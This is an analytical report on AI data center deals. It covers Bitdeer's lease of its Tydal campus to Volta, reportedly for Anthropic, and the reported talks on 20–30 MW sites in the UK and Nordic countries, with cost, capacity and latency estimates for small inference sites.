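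When Bitdeer announced the lease, the letters were "anticipated" and still subject to conditions. Bitdeer can end the lease if Volta misses certain deadlines for arranging them. This protects Bitdeer from having a tenant without backing, but it means Anthropic could lose its place at Tydal because of a problem between Volta and its banks.

### Who has named Anthropic

None of the companies at Tydal named Anthropic when they announced the lease. Bitdeer said only that all the leased capacity would run Nvidia chips for "a leading AI lab", and Volta's chief executive, Ricard Boada, mentioned no customer in his statement. The Norwegian subsidiary added that the lab is American, according to Evertiq's *I norska Tydal bygger Bitdeer AI-datacenter för 45 miljarder* (2026).

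Digi.no's *Gigantkontrakt for KI-datasenter* (2026) reported that Bryhni could not name the customer because the contract does not allow it. He said the American company would sell AI services to Europe and have many customers in Norway. That description fits Anthropic, but it also fits OpenAI.

Bloomberg identified Anthropic as the customer. Other outlets soon repeated the name, some without citing a source, so the number of articles naming Anthropic does not show independent confirmation. Bloomberg also reported the price and length of the contract, which suggests its information came from someone who knew the terms. In *Hvis du er et elektron, er Tydal veldig sentralt*, published on 20 November, Viseth (2026) still called the customer's identity a secret and credited Bloomberg with the name.

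The lease terms come from a company accountable to the US securities regulator for what it publishes. The $10 billion figure, the six years and Anthropic's name come from press reports, which are probably accurate.

### The conflicting figures for capacity and price

Reports on Tydal give its capacity as 121, 133 or 180 MW, and all three numbers are correct. Volta is leasing 121 MW of IT capacity. Bitdeer estimates that those computers will need 133 MW of facility power, which follows from its target PUE of about 1.1:

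121 MW × 1.1 = 133 MW

The campus has 180 MW of facility power. The remaining 47 MW of that is for two more halls that Bitdeer is keeping for other AI work.

A PUE of 1.1 is ambitious, and Bitdeer will not know whether it has reached that target until the computers have run for a year. At the average PUE of 1.52 in Uptime Institute's survey, 121 MW of computers would need 184 MW, more than the campus has.

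Reports also differ on the lease's value in Norwegian kroner. Digi.no reported 55 billion kroner for the 16 years, while Evertiq reported about 45 billion. The 55 billion is almost certainly a mistake. Bitdeer's release gives the amount only in dollars, as $4.7 billion. Digi.no converts $250 million to 2.4 billion kroner in the same article, or 9.6 kroner to the dollar, and at that rate the lease is worth 45 billion kroner. Digi.no's figure for the extended lease, nearly 76 billion kroner, also fits a rate of about 9.5, whereas 55 billion would require a rate of 11.7. Bryhni told Viseth in November that the contract was worth 45 billion kroner, "and perhaps a little more".

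In the same interview, Bryhni gave a much larger figure that is hard to believe. He said Volta had described its equipment investment as about ten times the value of the contract, and he put that investment at 500 billion kroner (roughly $52 billion). That is five times everything Anthropic has reportedly agreed to pay Volta, and no lender would finance computers on those terms. He may have started from the wrong figure. Bitdeer still had to spend $500 million on the building, and ten times that is $5 billion, the amount Volta was trying to borrow.

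### The schedule and the state of construction

Bitdeer divided Volta's space into two equal phases across four data halls. It has published dates for the phases but not for each hall.

| Part of the campus | Capacity | Planned start | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | About 60 MW of IT capacity | 31 December 2026 | Volta's customer |
| Phase 2 | About 60 MW of IT capacity | 31 March 2027 | Volta's customer |
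| Two further halls | 47 MW of facility power | Second half of 2027 | Bitdeer |

Volta's four halls at Tydal will average about 30 MW of IT capacity each, roughly the size of the largest deal that CNBC said Anthropic was discussing a month later.

Bitdeer's AI cloud business will sell computing power from the two further halls. Bryhni has donated one million hours of the site's chip time to his employer, the research institute Simula Met, and to the university NTNU, and he plans to donate another million.

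If the first phase opens on time, Volta will have computers running six months after signing the lease, and Anthropic would get Vera Rubin chips there about a year earlier than at Nscale's Monarch campus. That speed probably best explains why Anthropic, which has gigawatts on order, would buy from a small site and an untested supplier. In the spring it had been turning away usage for lack of chips, and 60 MW at the end of 2026 would help sooner than several hundred megawatts at the end of 2027.

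Bryhni told Viseth that on 20 November, six weeks before the deadline, the site was "an anthill". Hundreds of workers were installing new fiber-optic cables and what Bryhni calls the largest battery in the Nordic countries, which is supposed to carry the whole 180 MW. The battery lets the data center draw less from the grid when the grid is strained. Separate equipment smooths out the uneven power use of the AI chips.

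The project had been at risk earlier that month, when Statnett, which runs Norway's main power grid, stopped new power reservations for data centers until 1 August 2027. The freeze also affected projects that were about to connect. According to *Disse nært forestående datasentrene rammes av Statnett-frysen* (Sævold, 2026), only six of the 24 reservations with a connection date before August could go ahead as normal. Viseth writes that a stop could have put Tydal in breach of contract, at great cost, but that after a few hectic hours it was cleared to start as planned.

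The remaining risk to the schedule is the computers. Bitdeer has to finish the halls, but Volta can fill them only if Dell and Nvidia deliver a new generation of chips on time and Volta can pay for them. A "start" on 31 December could mean only that Volta begins paying rent, in which case Anthropic might have to wait longer for Volta to install and test the machines.

### Volta's search for $5 billion

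Boada and Sofia Gumuzio, who had both worked in the infrastructure business of the investment company Brookfield, founded Volta at the start of 2026. By August it had raised $300 million from investors including Andreessen Horowitz, Nvidia and Michael Dell, who valued it at $2.4 billion. Its lease at Tydal would use up nearly all of the $300 million in a little over a year, not counting the cost of chips.

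The rest has to come from lenders. On 27 August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *JPMorgan leads a $5B debt package for Volta's AI data centre buildout* that the bank had begun sounding out lenders for a $5 billion loan. Earlier that month, Volta had announced a $5 billion infrastructure program with Azora, a Spanish asset manager. Stanciuc points out that nobody had said whether JPMorgan was raising the same $5 billion or a further $5 billion. Volta may have been seeking either $5 billion or $10 billion, and funding totals based on press reports could easily count the same money twice.

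Nvidia and Michael Dell also stand to gain from Volta's success beyond their shares in it, because Volta will spend much of what it borrows on Nvidia's chips and Dell's computers. Critics of Anthropic's American agreements worried about similar circular deals. But the $300 million is small compared with the cost of the equipment, and most of the money would come from lenders who do not sell computers and will want to know who will repay them.

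### Doubts about the supplier and the landlord

Stanciuc's main concern is that Anthropic is contracted to Volta for six years, but Volta cannot leave Tydal for ten. If Anthropic did not renew, Volta would have to find another customer or pay for four more years of space without one.

If both contracts start at about the same time, Volta would have no guaranteed customer for the seventh to tenth years of its lease. Based on the lease terms, it would owe Bitdeer about $1.2 billion for those years, plus electricity. The $1.3 billion in letters of credit would roughly cover that rent if they stay in force at their full value, though Bitdeer has not explained how it arrived at that amount. The letters would not help the lenders who paid for the chips. Those lenders will probably want Volta to repay most of the debt within Anthropic's six years, because the chips will be old and worth much less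 by the end of that period.

The mismatch is also normal in this business. Cloud companies have always rented buildings for longer than their customers commit to using them, and they make money by filling the space again. Volta is unusual because it has one very large customer, no record of running a data center of this size, and little money of its own to survive a bad year. But a powered site in a country that has just restricted new connections should be easier to fill than most, and Volta could put newer chips in it.

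Volta has not answered these doubts in public, and neither it nor JPMorgan would comment on the loan. Boada's statement in August described the strengths of the partnership, which combines Bitdeer's data center with what he called Volta's "capital formation capabilities". If large banks are willing to promise $1.3 billion on Volta's behalf, they have presumably examined its contract with Anthropic and found it sound, but this answers the doubts only once the banks have issued the letters.

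Bitdeer has financial problems too. It lost $92.3 million in the second quarter of 2026 and had $496.3 million in cash, including restricted cash, at the end of June, according to results it published six days after announcing the lease (Bitdeer, 2026). The remaining work at Tydal would cost about $500 million, roughly equal to all of that cash. Bitdeer's loss grew to $125.5 million in the third quarter (EconoTimes, *Bitdeer Posts $320.7 Million in Third-Quarter Revenue as Net Loss Widens*, 2026).

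Bitdeer plans to borrow the money for Tydal, and *Bitdeer 豪擲 47 億美元深耕挪威 AI 算力 營運轉型受矚* (吳, 2026) reports concern about whether the company can carry more debt. 吳 also notes that Bitdeer replaced its auditor the day before it announced the lease, which could make investors look harder at its accounts. The change is not much of a warning sign in itself, since the new auditor is Deloitte, one of the world's four largest accounting firms. The debt is more serious, because if Bitdeer could not finish the hall, Volta would have nowhere to put its computers.

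Bitdeer says the lease will pay for the loan. It expects to keep about 90 percent of the rent after the direct costs of running the building, or around $210 million in the first full year. At that rate, it could recover the remaining $500 million in less than three years, before interest, tax and the cost of running the company. Bitdeer also expects to borrow more against Tydal than the site needs and spend the difference on other AI projects. That would help it expand, but it would owe more if Volta stopped paying.

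The lease was still in place on 10 November, when Bitdeer listed it in its third-quarter results at the same value and capacity as in August, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bitdeer Q3 2026 earnings* (2026). Bitdeer had evidently not used its right to end the agreement over the bank letters.

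## What was reported in September 2026 about the UK and Nordic talks

If Anthropic is the customer at Tydal, as Bloomberg reported, it already had 121 MW of capacity on the way in Norway when CNBC published its report on 18 September. The deals CNBC described were about a fifth of that size.

### The claims and the people behind them

CNBC made three claims about talks, with a different number of sources for each. The table uses the count given by 李.

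| Claim | Unnamed sources | Company's response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic explored deals of 20–30 MW in the UK and the Nordic countries | Four | Declined to comment |
| OpenAI looked for similar deals in the Nordic countries | Two of those four | General statement about its suppliers |
| Both companies discussed deals of this size in the United States | One | As above |

It is unclear whether the person who described the American talks was one of the four. 李 treats this person as an additional source, as does Santos (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI pursue smaller AI data center deals*. But 东方财富网's *数据中心需求生变* (2026), a story from the Chinese news agency Cailian Press, describes the person as one of the four. CNBC therefore had either four or five sources. Either way, the American claim rests on one person, and the European claim is unaffected.

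The claim about the UK alone might have fewer than four sources, because CNBC's four sources may not all have known about both regions. If two knew of a site in England and the other two knew of one in Sweden, CNBC could still write that four people described talks in the UK and the Nordic countries.

Other outlets repeated CNBC's story within hours, apparently without sources of their own. Santos does not credit CNBC but includes the same claims, OpenAI statement and analyst's comments, so the article is almost certainly based on CNBC's. InternetUA's *OpenAI та Anthropic шукають невеликі дата-центри для ШІ* (2026) cites the trade publication Data Center Dynamics, which was relaying CNBC's report.

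Some details changed as outlets repeated the story. 李 dates Anthropic's contract with Nscale to August 2025, a year too early, and credits the same forecast to Structure Research in one paragraph and to JLL in another. InternetUA says OpenAI is looking in Scandinavia, which usually excludes Finland and Iceland, while the other outlets say the Nordic countries.

The headline of ServerNews' *Anthropic и OpenAI переключились на аренду небольших ИИ ЦОД* (2026) contains the largest distortion, the claim that Anthropic and OpenAI have "switched" to renting small data centers. The article itself describes small deals as an addition to the large ones. Anthropic had not switched. In the same month, ServerNews put the company's agreements over eleven months at 14.8 GW, and it had just reported Anthropic's first Australian lease, at one of the largest AI data centers in the world.

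### What the companies said

Anthropic declined to comment, according to Santos, as it probably would have whether or not the talks were taking place. Neither Anthropic nor Nscale had confirmed their $45 billion contract when the news came out three weeks earlier, although the press already had the price and the site.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was building a diverse set of computing suppliers to meet growing demand around the world, and that different workloads need different infrastructure. 东方财富网 reports that the spokesperson added that OpenAI therefore talks to a range of partners and judges each opportunity on its requirements, performance, reliability, timing and cost. Santos reports that the company would not discuss any particular negotiation.

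The statement is compatible with small deals in the Nordic countries, but it would be equally true if OpenAI had never looked at a site there. OpenAI could have said the story was wrong and did not, which slightly supports the claims about OpenAI but barely supports the claim about Anthropic.

### How much four unnamed sources can establish

Four sources are better than one because they are less likely to have all misunderstood the talks or made them up, but how much better depends on whether they learned about the talks separately. Their accounts would be strong evidence if they worked at different companies and had each dealt with Anthropic, but little better than one person's account if they were colleagues who had heard about the talks in the same meeting. Santos says they asked for anonymity because the negotiations were private, but no outlet that relayed the story says where they worked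 or whether they took part in the talks.

The sources' motives also matter, because a developer or broker could make a single inquiry sound more serious than it was. A developer with an empty building benefits if lenders and other tenants believe Anthropic is interested, and a broker might want to promote a market. Readers can't allow for these motives because they don't know who the sources were, though CNBC presumably did.

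The claim is also plausible. Anthropic was short of computing power and had advertised in London for a negotiator who knew the Nordic market, as BeBeez noted. A company in that position would probably ask landlords there what they had available. Together with the four sources, this makes it very likely that some talks took place.

Concluding that there is a deal would require much better evidence, because most buyers talk to more suppliers than they end up using, and most suppliers talk to more than one buyer. For example, one person told Capelouto that Google and Microsoft were both in talks for the Monarch campus capacity that went to Anthropic. A news story about Google's talks with Nscale would have been correct at the time, but not evidence of a deal.

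The coverage also does not indicate how far the talks had progressed. Santos writes that Anthropic "has explored agreements", which could describe anything from a call to a broker to a lease that only needs a signature. Steps in between include a letter of intent, like Microsoft's at Monarch, and a conditional lease, like the one at Tydal.

On 9 April OpenAI paused Stargate UK, a publicly announced project to rent Nvidia chips from Nscale, and blamed regulation and energy prices. According to McCallion's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*, news followed a week later that OpenAI would not rent directly from Nscale in Norway either. Five months after that, two of CNBC's sources said OpenAI was looking for capacity in the Nordic countries again, in smaller amounts. CNBC does not report any of its sources saying that OpenAI had returned to the UK.

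### What is missing

No outlet names an operator, site or town, or says which Nordic countries Anthropic was considering. "The Nordics" normally means Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden. The choice of country matters a lot because Norway and Finland had quite different rules in late 2026 for companies seeking power.

The type of contract is also unknown. Anthropic could have been discussing leases for empty buildings, compute contracts or both. Baxtel's *Data Center News* (2026) says that OpenAI held its talks with data center operators, which suggests that OpenAI was discussing leases. The London job suggests the same for Anthropic, but only indirectly, and Anthropic's one known agreement in the region is a compute contract.

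The reports give no price, contract length or start date. Several outlets say that small deals bring capacity into use sooner, but they are describing small deals in general. CNBC's sources do not appear to have said what Anthropic would use the computers for. Baxtel writes that the deals are "likely for inference workloads", which is a reasonable guess based on an analyst's comments about which work suits small sites.

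It is also unclear whether the talks were still going on when CNBC wrote about them. The coverage says that Anthropic "has explored" deals, and everything CNBC attributed to its sources about Anthropic could still be true if the talks had ended in August.

Missing details are normal in a story about private negotiations and do not make it less likely to be true, but they make it hard to check. If Anthropic later signed for 25 MW in Sweden, nobody outside the companies could tell whether that was one of the deals in CNBC's report. If Anthropic signed nothing, the report could still have been correct.

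### One deal or the whole region

"Talks for 20–30 MW in the UK and the Nordic countries" could mean 20–30 MW per deal or in total. If the figure is per deal, two deals would add up to 40–60 MW and ten to 200–300 MW. If it is the total, Anthropic wanted one or two very small deals in the entire region.

The coverage supports the first reading. Santos refers to agreements "in that size range", Baxtel to "20–30MW capacity deals", and ServerNews to deals for 20–30 MW. None describes the figure as a total. All three rely on CNBC, so their matching accounts are good evidence of what CNBC wrote, but they do not show that CNBC's sources meant the same thing.

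CNBC's sources used the same range for Anthropic in Europe, for OpenAI in the Nordic countries and for both companies in the United States, which is a second reason to read it as the size of a single deal rather than a regional total. Two companies would be unlikely to want the same total in every region. A common deal size is much more plausible because it would depend on how much power landlords tend to have free at one site, and both companies would be choosing from the same landlords.

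A total of 20–30 MW, spread over as many as six countries, would also be tiny for Anthropic. It would be at most a quarter of what the company is reportedly getting from Tydal alone.

Some outlets go further and treat 20–30 MW as the size of each data center. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) refers to "20-30 MW facilities" in its headline, and InternetUA also describes sites of that size. This may be wrong even if the deals were as large as CNBC said, because a tenant can rent part of a building. For example, renting one of Volta's four halls at Tydal would be a deal of about 30 MW on a 180 MW campus. Jabez Tan, head of research at Structure Research, talked about getting a few megawatts "at an existing powered site", which also sounds more like part of a site than a whole one.

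Anthropic most likely discussed separate deals of about 20–30 MW each, but the number of deals is unknown. It is also unclear whether those megawatts are IT capacity or facility power.

### What a deal of this size might cost

Nobody has reported a price. The figures below are rough estimates based on two of Anthropic's other contracts, and Anthropic is not known to have offered or paid these amounts in the talks.

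For a compute contract, the nearest comparison is Anthropic's agreement with Volta. Dividing its reported price by its length and by the capacity at Tydal gives a yearly price per megawatt:

$10 billion ÷ 6 years ÷ 121 MW = about $13.8 million

By the same method, the Nscale contract that Kobie described comes out somewhat higher, at about $16.3 million.

For an empty building, the comparison is Volta's own lease from Bitdeer:

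$4.7 billion ÷ 16 years ÷ 121 MW = about $2.4 million

| Basis of estimate | Chips included | Per MW per year | 20 MW per year | 30 MW per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volta's contract with Anthropic | Yes | $13.8 million | $275 million | $413 million |
| Nscale's contract with Anthropic | Yes | $16.3 million | $326 million | $489 million |
| Volta's lease at Tydal | No | $2.4 million | $49 million | $73 million |

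One deal that includes chips would therefore cost roughly $275 million to $490 million a year, or $1.7 billion to $2.9 billion over six years. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill was $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so a deal like this would add about 1 percent to its spending. The same capacity without chips would cost about $49 million to $73 million a year.

The building costs about one-sixth as much, but Anthropic would still have to pay for chips, electricity and staff, so the lower price does not make a lease the better deal.

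The Volta figure of $13.8 million per megawatt is best read as an upper limit for that contract, because the calculation counts all $10 billion of computing as coming from Tydal, when only part of it is to come from there. If Tydal supplied two-thirds, the price would be about $9.2 million per megawatt, and 20 MW would cost $184 million a year.

The Nscale figure could also be too low, because reports do not say whether the 460 MW is IT capacity or facility power. If it is facility power and the site has a PUE of 1.3, Anthropic is paying about $21 million a year for each megawatt that reaches the computers, and 30 MW of IT capacity would cost around $640 million a year. But Anthropic may pay less than the headline price, since EconoTimes reported that the payments in Nscale's filing are conditional.

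Both contracts are also for Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips. A supplier with older chips already installed might charge less, or it might charge more if it could offer them immediately while Anthropic was short of computing power.

The lease estimate also depends on timing, because Volta's rent rises by 3 percent a year. The rent starts at about $1.9 million per megawatt and does not reach the $2.4 million average until about halfway through the 16 years. At the starting rate, 20–30 MW would cost $39 million to $58 million in the first year.

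### Why a small UK site could cost more

Tydal is a cheap place to run computers, with a cold climate, a target power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.1 and an existing grid connection. At the survey average of 1.52, the same computers would use 38 percent more electricity. Guards, technicians and lawyers cost more per megawatt at small sites.

Electricity also costs more in Britain. OpenAI gave energy prices as a reason for pausing its UK project, and McCallion notes that they are significantly lower in the Nordic countries. An extra $50 per megawatt hour would add $14 million to the annual bill of a 25 MW site that uses 285 gigawatt hours a year. That is nearly a quarter of the estimated rent for an empty building of that size, but only about 4 percent of the price of a compute contract, because most of that price is for chips, which cost much the same in London as in Norway.

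A UK landlord might also be able to ask for more rent, since sites with working connections are scarce around London. Nscale apparently found another customer soon after OpenAI paused its project. Google was to rent the capacity at the London site, according to a Bloomberg report that McCallion cites. A landlord with that much demand has little reason to discount 25 MW, and may want a higher price for a short contract than Bitdeer accepted for one of at least ten years.

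The costs could be lower if an operator had an empty hall in a finished data center with enough power and cooling for AI chips. The operator would have few construction costs left to recover and might accept a modest rent rather than leave the hall empty. But many older halls were designed for racks that draw a few kilowatts each, and refitting one for AI could use up the savings.

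## Why an AI company might want a site of 20 to 30 MW

A small site can cost more per megawatt than a large one, so an AI company needs a reason other than cost to want it. According to ServerNews, Jabez Tan of Structure Research said in September 2026 that getting a few megawatts at a site that already has power can be more practical than waiting for a much larger block, and that inference can run on separate small clusters.

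### How much time a powered site saves

The average wait for a grid connection in the main data center markets is more than four years, according to JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* (2026). Some American developers wait up to a decade, according to AI Nexus Daily's *Your Next AI Query May Travel Where the Power Is* (2026), a repost of an IEEE Spectrum article. A company that moves into a powered site skips that wait and only has to fit out the building. Crusoe (2026) says it can deliver small factory-built data centers in as little as three months.

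| Route to new capacity | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| New grid connection in a main market | Over four years on average | JLL |
| Nscale's Monarch campus, with its own power plant | About 16 months from news of the contract to planned first use | Kobie |
| Converting the bitcoin mine at Tydal | Nine months from hiring the contractor to the planned start | Bitdeer |
| Factory-built data centers | As little as three months | Crusoe |
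| SpaceX's working data center in Memphis | Within a month | Axios |

Ordinary delays would not close the gap between a few months and four years, even though Crusoe's three months is a best case from a company selling the product and the Monarch and Tydal dates are only plans.

The two fastest sites that Anthropic has reportedly used or booked are both large. Tydal has 121 MW of IT capacity for one tenant, and the Memphis site has more than 300 MW. They were quick because they already had power, whereas a 25 MW site without a grid connection could take years. Small deals are attractive mainly because other tenants have already taken most of the large powered blocks.

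JLL puts global occupancy at 97 percent. If that rate applies to leased data centers, which had about 42 GW of capacity in 2025, about 1.3 GW was empty worldwide. That equals roughly 50 blocks of 25 MW, though many of the empty blocks are probably smaller. JLL also reports that developers prefer to lease hundreds of megawatts to a single tenant, which leaves the smaller leftover spaces for other tenants. *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* (Cawley, 2026) reports that by late November tenants were taking new capacity as soon as developers finished it. An AI company looking for space it can use soon may therefore find little on offer above 20 or 30 MW.

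A building that already has power may still need a lot of work. A current Nvidia rack with 72 chips draws about 130 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, while a typical rack in an ordinary data center draws 4 or 5 kilowatts. *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink* (Saxena, 2026) reports that operators are upgrading their electrical systems to cope with denser racks. Even the former bitcoin mine at Tydal was going to need nine months of work.

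Big projects are also likely to finish late. More than half of data center projects ran late in 2025, according to JLL, and shortages of skilled labor and equipment now threaten even projects backed by the largest technology companies (Martucci, 2026, *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*). Martucci also lists local opposition as a threat. A tenant in an existing hall should meet less opposition, but it still has to compete for the same electricians and transformers.

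### What an early start is worth

Anthropic has been pressing its partners to speed up $530 billion of data center leasing deals because each server it plugs in sooner could be very profitable, according to Vaughan's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint*. Parekh's *AI: Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint* (2026), which draws on the same reporting, puts the gain at $1.3 billion for each month saved.

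The $1.3 billion must refer to far more than 25 MW. At the price per megawatt estimated from Anthropic's reported contract with Volta, 25 MW would cost about $29 million a month. Anthropic earned about $1.70 for each dollar it spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the site would bring in about $49 million a month, $20 million more than it cost, so opening a year earlier would be worth about $240 million. A site that only served customers could be worth more, because the $1.70 average also includes spending on computing for research.

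Even if a small site cost 20 percent more than a large one, Anthropic would be about $14 million better off for every month that the small site opened sooner. This assumes that Anthropic is short of chips. If it already had enough to answer every request, a new site would add costs and hardly any revenue, and the company would do better to wait for the cheaper large site.

### Why inference divides more easily than training

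A model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. In training, each group of chips processes its own share of the data and calculates how the weights should change. The groups then combine their results into a single update, which every group needs before it can start the next step. AI Nexus Daily reports that training Meta's Llama 3.1 took about two and a half months on 16,000 chips connected by special high-speed links.

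Now suppose half the chips are in London and half in Oslo. For a model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, one set of changes is 2 terabytes. Sending it over a 400-gigabit-per-second line would take 40 seconds. If calculating the changes takes ten seconds, the chips are idle four-fifths of the time. Developers can reduce the idle time by exchanging results less often or paying for much faster lines, and Crusoe lists training on groups of its small units as one use for those units. But both methods make training harder, and a single large cluster avoids the problem.

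Inference leaves the weights unchanged, so copies of a model have no results to combine, and a copy in Norway can run independently of one in Virginia. A routing system sends each user's request to a site with a free copy, which generates the answer piece by piece and sends it back. The request and the answer are usually only a few kilobytes of text.

Running a model at several sites creates two complications. Each copy of the model keeps intermediate results in memory to avoid reprocessing a long conversation. If the user's next message goes to a different site, that site must fetch those results or recalculate them, so the routing system should usually send a conversation back to the same site. Each site also needs every new version of the model, but this is a small burden, since sending 2 terabytes over a line of 10 gigabits per second would take about 27 minutes.

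Some training work can also be split easily across sites. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and the developer trains it on the results. Making the attempts is a form of inference, so small sites could do it and send the results to a central cluster, as long as they received updated weights often enough. Anthropic could therefore use a small site for research as well as for customers.

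Tan's point about inference explains why a small site is acceptable, but not why a company would prefer one, since a 500 MW campus can run independent copies of a model just as well as twenty small sites can. The stronger reason to choose a small site is speed, which is an advantage only because inference can be split across sites.

### What 25 MW could run

At 130 kilowatts for a rack of 72 Nvidia chips, 25 MW of IT capacity is enough for about 13,800 chips, which is in line with Nscale's plans for its Texas site:

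25,000 kW ÷ 130 kW = about 192 racks

192 racks × 72 chips = about 13,800 chips

If storage and networking outside the racks took 10 percent of the power, the site would have about 12,500 chips instead.

Anthropic does not publish the size of its models, so the number of copies of a model a site could run is a guess. A model with two trillion weights stored at one byte each, for example, would need 2 terabytes of memory. Nvidia's GB300 chip has 288 gigabytes, so seven chips could hold the weights but would have almost no space left for users' conversations. Sixteen chips would have 4.6 terabytes, with more than half of it free for conversations.

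| Chips per copy | Memory left for conversations | Copies at a 25 MW site |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.6 terabytes | About 860 |
| 72 (a whole rack) | 18.7 terabytes | About 190 |

Fewer copies of a model can serve just as many users, because a copy spread over a whole rack can handle many more conversations at once. The chips in a rack have very fast links to each other, and a model five times as large would still fit in one rack.

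That large models span many chips is therefore a weak objection to a 25 MW site. It matters more for a 1 MW site, which could power only seven of these racks. If each copy of a model took one rack and one rack broke down, the 1 MW site would lose a seventh of its capacity, while the 25 MW site would lose about half a percent.

### How much distance slows an answer

JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Market Outlook* says inference has to spread out geographically to reduce latency, the delay before a user gets a response. For a chatbot, the saving is small. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so a round trip to the data centers of northern Virginia takes at least 59 milliseconds from London, about 5,900 kilometers away, and at least 62 from Oslo. Cables do not run straight and the equipment along them adds delay, so 75 to 100 milliseconds is more realistic.

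Suppose a model takes half a second to begin its answer and then writes 80 tokens (pieces of words) per second. A 300-word answer, or about 400 tokens, would take 5.5 seconds. Moving the model from Virginia to the user's city would save less than 2 percent of that, and few people would notice. A coding agent that contacts the user's computer 200 times during a task would save up to 20 seconds, but the task would take almost 17 minutes if the model needed five seconds for each step.

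Delay matters in spoken conversation because people usually wait only about a fifth of a second before replying, and sending data across the Atlantic would take up to half that time. Games and live graphics need even shorter delays. NVIDIA promotes a network in which the cable company Spectrum has sites less than 10 milliseconds from 500 million devices. Spectrum is using the network first to render graphics for media production.

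Latency could justify running some of Claude's services in Europe, but it doesn't explain the size of the site. A signal can travel from London to Oslo and back in as little as 12 milliseconds, so one large campus in Norway could serve both cities.

### The forecast that inference will overtake training

Several outlets supported the case for small sites by citing JLL's January 2026 forecast that inference will overtake training in 2027. The gigawatt figures in the table are JLL's percentages multiplied by its totals of about 103 GW for 2025 and 200 GW for 2030.

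| Workload | 2025 | 2030 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI inference | 9% (9 GW) | 37% (74 GW) |
| AI training | 14% (14 GW) | 13% (26 GW) |
| Everything else | 77% (79 GW) | 50% (100 GW) |

Training's share of capacity barely changes by 2030, but the amount of training capacity nearly doubles because the whole industry is growing. Developers will therefore keep building large clusters too.

McKinsey's *The future of AI workloads* similarly forecasts that inference will make up roughly 30 to 40 percent of data center demand in 2030. The agreement makes the forecasts slightly more credible, although both firms advise companies in the industry and may share assumptions. JLL also warns that the growth depends on applications that "do not yet exist at scale".

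Growth in inference may favor large sites at first. JLL predicts that 80 percent of the world's AI inference will initially run in fewer than 50 clusters because large, centralized sites are cheaper and perform better. For the 9 GW of 2025, that would average about 150 MW per cluster, six times the size of the deals that CNBC described. JLL expects the move to regional inference hubs between 2027 and 2032. Anthropic would be slightly early by that forecast, which would make sense if it was short of chips and could not wait for a cheaper, larger site.

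### Nvidia's substation sites and Crusoe's small units

Other companies began planning small inference sites months before CNBC's report. On 3 February 2026, the nonprofit Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) announced a study with Nvidia, the warehouse owner Prologis and the data center builder InfraPartners, according to the American Public Power Association. They are studying sites of 5 to 20 MW next to substations with spare power. EPRI wanted at least five pilot sites in development in the United States by the end of 2026. By May the partners were planning about 25 across five utilities, AI Nexus Daily reports.

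EPRI's Ben Sooter said substations have about 5 MW available on average and 20 MW at most, too little to interest most operators. The partners want to run many such sites as if they were one. When a substation comes under strain, its data center would send requests to another site. Nvidia and EPRI expect this to happen about 0.1 percent of the time, or nine hours a year. Sooter said moving work between sites this way can double the total power available.

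Nvidia's Marc Spieler said the United States has 55,000 substations. At 5 MW each, they would provide 275 GW, more than JLL's 2030 forecast for all the world's data centers. The total assumes that every substation has land and a suitable building nearby, and that power plants and long-distance lines could supply them all at once. The study is also weak evidence about Anthropic's plans, because a 25 MW site would be too big for even the best of these substations.

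Crusoe is a closer comparison because it already sells computing to AI companies. It developed the campus in Abilene, Texas, that OpenAI uses, and now also makes small units called Spark, mainly for inference. Each unit is a little larger than a shipping container and provides about 1 MW, while each building at Abilene draws more than 100 MW, according to Forbes. A deal of 20 to 30 MW would take about 20 to 30 Spark units.

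Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, said that running inference at Abilene's scale could be "a bit of overkill", according to TechSpot's *This startup believes smaller, modular data centers can solve AI's infrastructure bottleneck* (2026). ServerNews' *Crusoe, застройщик ЦОД OpenAI Stargate, привлекла $3,9 млрд* (2026) reports that Crusoe expects to do most of its cloud computing in Spark sites. In July, Energy Vault (2026) said it had started building a powered campus in Snyder, Texas, for Spark units.

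Crusoe was only beginning to make Spark units in quantity when Anthropic held its talks. It expected the first units from its new Colorado factory in the third quarter of 2026 and hoped to produce about 100 a year, enough for four sites of 25 MW. Lochmiller later said the factory could eventually reach 1 GW a year. The existing design is air-cooled, and Crusoe planned a liquid-cooled version for the second half of 2026 that could hold the densest new chips. Crusoe also had more than 6 GW of data center capacity under contract, so the small units supplement its large campuses rather than replace them.

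Crusoe also has small sites in the region Anthropic was exploring. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0* lists an expansion in Iceland and a 12 MW facility in Norway that is run with the operator Polar and has a planned expansion to 52 MW. No outlet has linked either to Anthropic's talks, but they show that an AI cloud company finds Nordic sites of this size worth running.

### The case against small sites

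The extra staff and less efficient cooling of a small site cost little compared with the chips. Keeping three people on duty around the clock takes about 15 employees, who would cost perhaps $1.5 million a year. If a small site had a PUE of 1.5 instead of 1.3, it would use an extra 5 MW, which at $80 per megawatt hour would cost $3.5 million a year. Together, these costs are less than 2 percent of the roughly $345 million a year that 25 MW would cost at Volta's rate.

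The Deep View quotes Crusoe's Erwan Menard as saying that the company's small units "compare well with a gigawatt data center" on cost per token. Menard is selling the units, but the arithmetic makes his claim believable if the operator of a small site pays the same price for chips. Rents per kilowatt do not appear to be much higher at small sites either. JLL puts the average rent for leases of 1 to 20 MW in Europe, the Middle East and Africa at about $152 per kilowatt per month in 2025, and Volta's much larger lease at Tydal starts at about $160.

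A bigger drawback is that several small sites need more spare capacity in total than one large campus. Suppose ten sites each serve an average load of 25 MW, which varies by about 10 percent, and each keeps enough spare chips to handle twice that variation. Each site needs 5 MW in reserve, or 50 MW across all ten. If demand at each site varies independently, the highs and lows partly cancel out when a single campus serves the combined load. The variation falls to 10 percent divided by the square root of ten, or about 3.2 percent, so the campus would need only about 16 MW in reserve.

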